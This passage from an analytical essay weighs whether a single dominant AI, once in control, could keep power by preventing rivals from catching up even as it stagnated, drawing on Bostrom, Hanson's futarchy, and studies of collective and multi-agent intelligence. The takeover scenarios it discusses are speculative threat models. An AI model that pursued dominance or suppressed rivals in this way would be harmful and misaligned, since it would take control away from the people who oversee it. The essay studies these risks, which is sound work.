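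A dominant AI might keep control even as it declined. It may need to be far ahead of everyone else to take control, but after that it only has to prevent others from catching up, which may take much less ability. According to Bostrom, when a single state stagnates, other states usually overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and foreign ideas and examples encourage reform. None of this would work in a bad singleton (a single power governing the whole world), although a good one might deliberately keep different societies within it.

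Hanson has described how a stagnating ruler could stay in power. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them, and he hopes it would be much more competent than existing governments. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a world government of this kind whose goal was to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while civilisation slowly shrank towards extinction. His argument that such systems decay offers little reassurance to anyone who fears that one AI will take over, because decay would end the AI's rule only if it weakened the AI's ability to suppress rivals while somebody could still become one.

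### Many AIs instead of one

Hanson's third premise is that populations escape decay. If a population can improve indefinitely but a single system can't, an intelligence explosion would be most likely to last in a population, so the premise doesn't rule out runaway improvement.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that any intelligence explosion will be collective, rather than one enormous mind improving itself. In their view, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, such as language, writing or bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the whole accounting system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together in changing combinations.

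Their main evidence about AI comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a debate between several points of view before answering, and that encouraging the debate makes them more accurate. This finding supports the idea that good reasoning is social. But the debate happens inside one model, so the finding also suggests that a single AI could produce some of the variety it needs without rivals.

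*Superminds Test* (2026) looked for collective intelligence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found hardly any. Together, the agents did no better than individual leading models on difficult reasoning, rarely combined information that was spread among them, and often failed at simple coordination. Most posts received no reply. The study concludes that large numbers of agents are not enough to produce collective intelligence. However, the agents had no common employer, wages or division of labour, so the test is weak evidence about what agents organised as a company could do. Evans and colleagues would probably agree, since they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents.

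For Genewein and colleagues, the word "collective" also covers both a market of independent agents and a centralised group that consists, at the extreme, of copies of one agent. Copies could exchange information so quickly that a single leader might deal with every member directly, without the layers of managers that slow down large firms. A set of copies with one goal counts here as a single dominant AI, so a collective explosion could still leave that AI without rivals.

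If the agents did compete, nobody would necessarily control where their improvement led. Assadi points out that digital minds could copy themselves easily and that their makers could modify them to suit their jobs, so under open competition they might evolve very quickly. He gives farming as a historical example of competition. It could feed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although the early farmers were more malnourished and more often ill than the hunter-gatherers they replaced.
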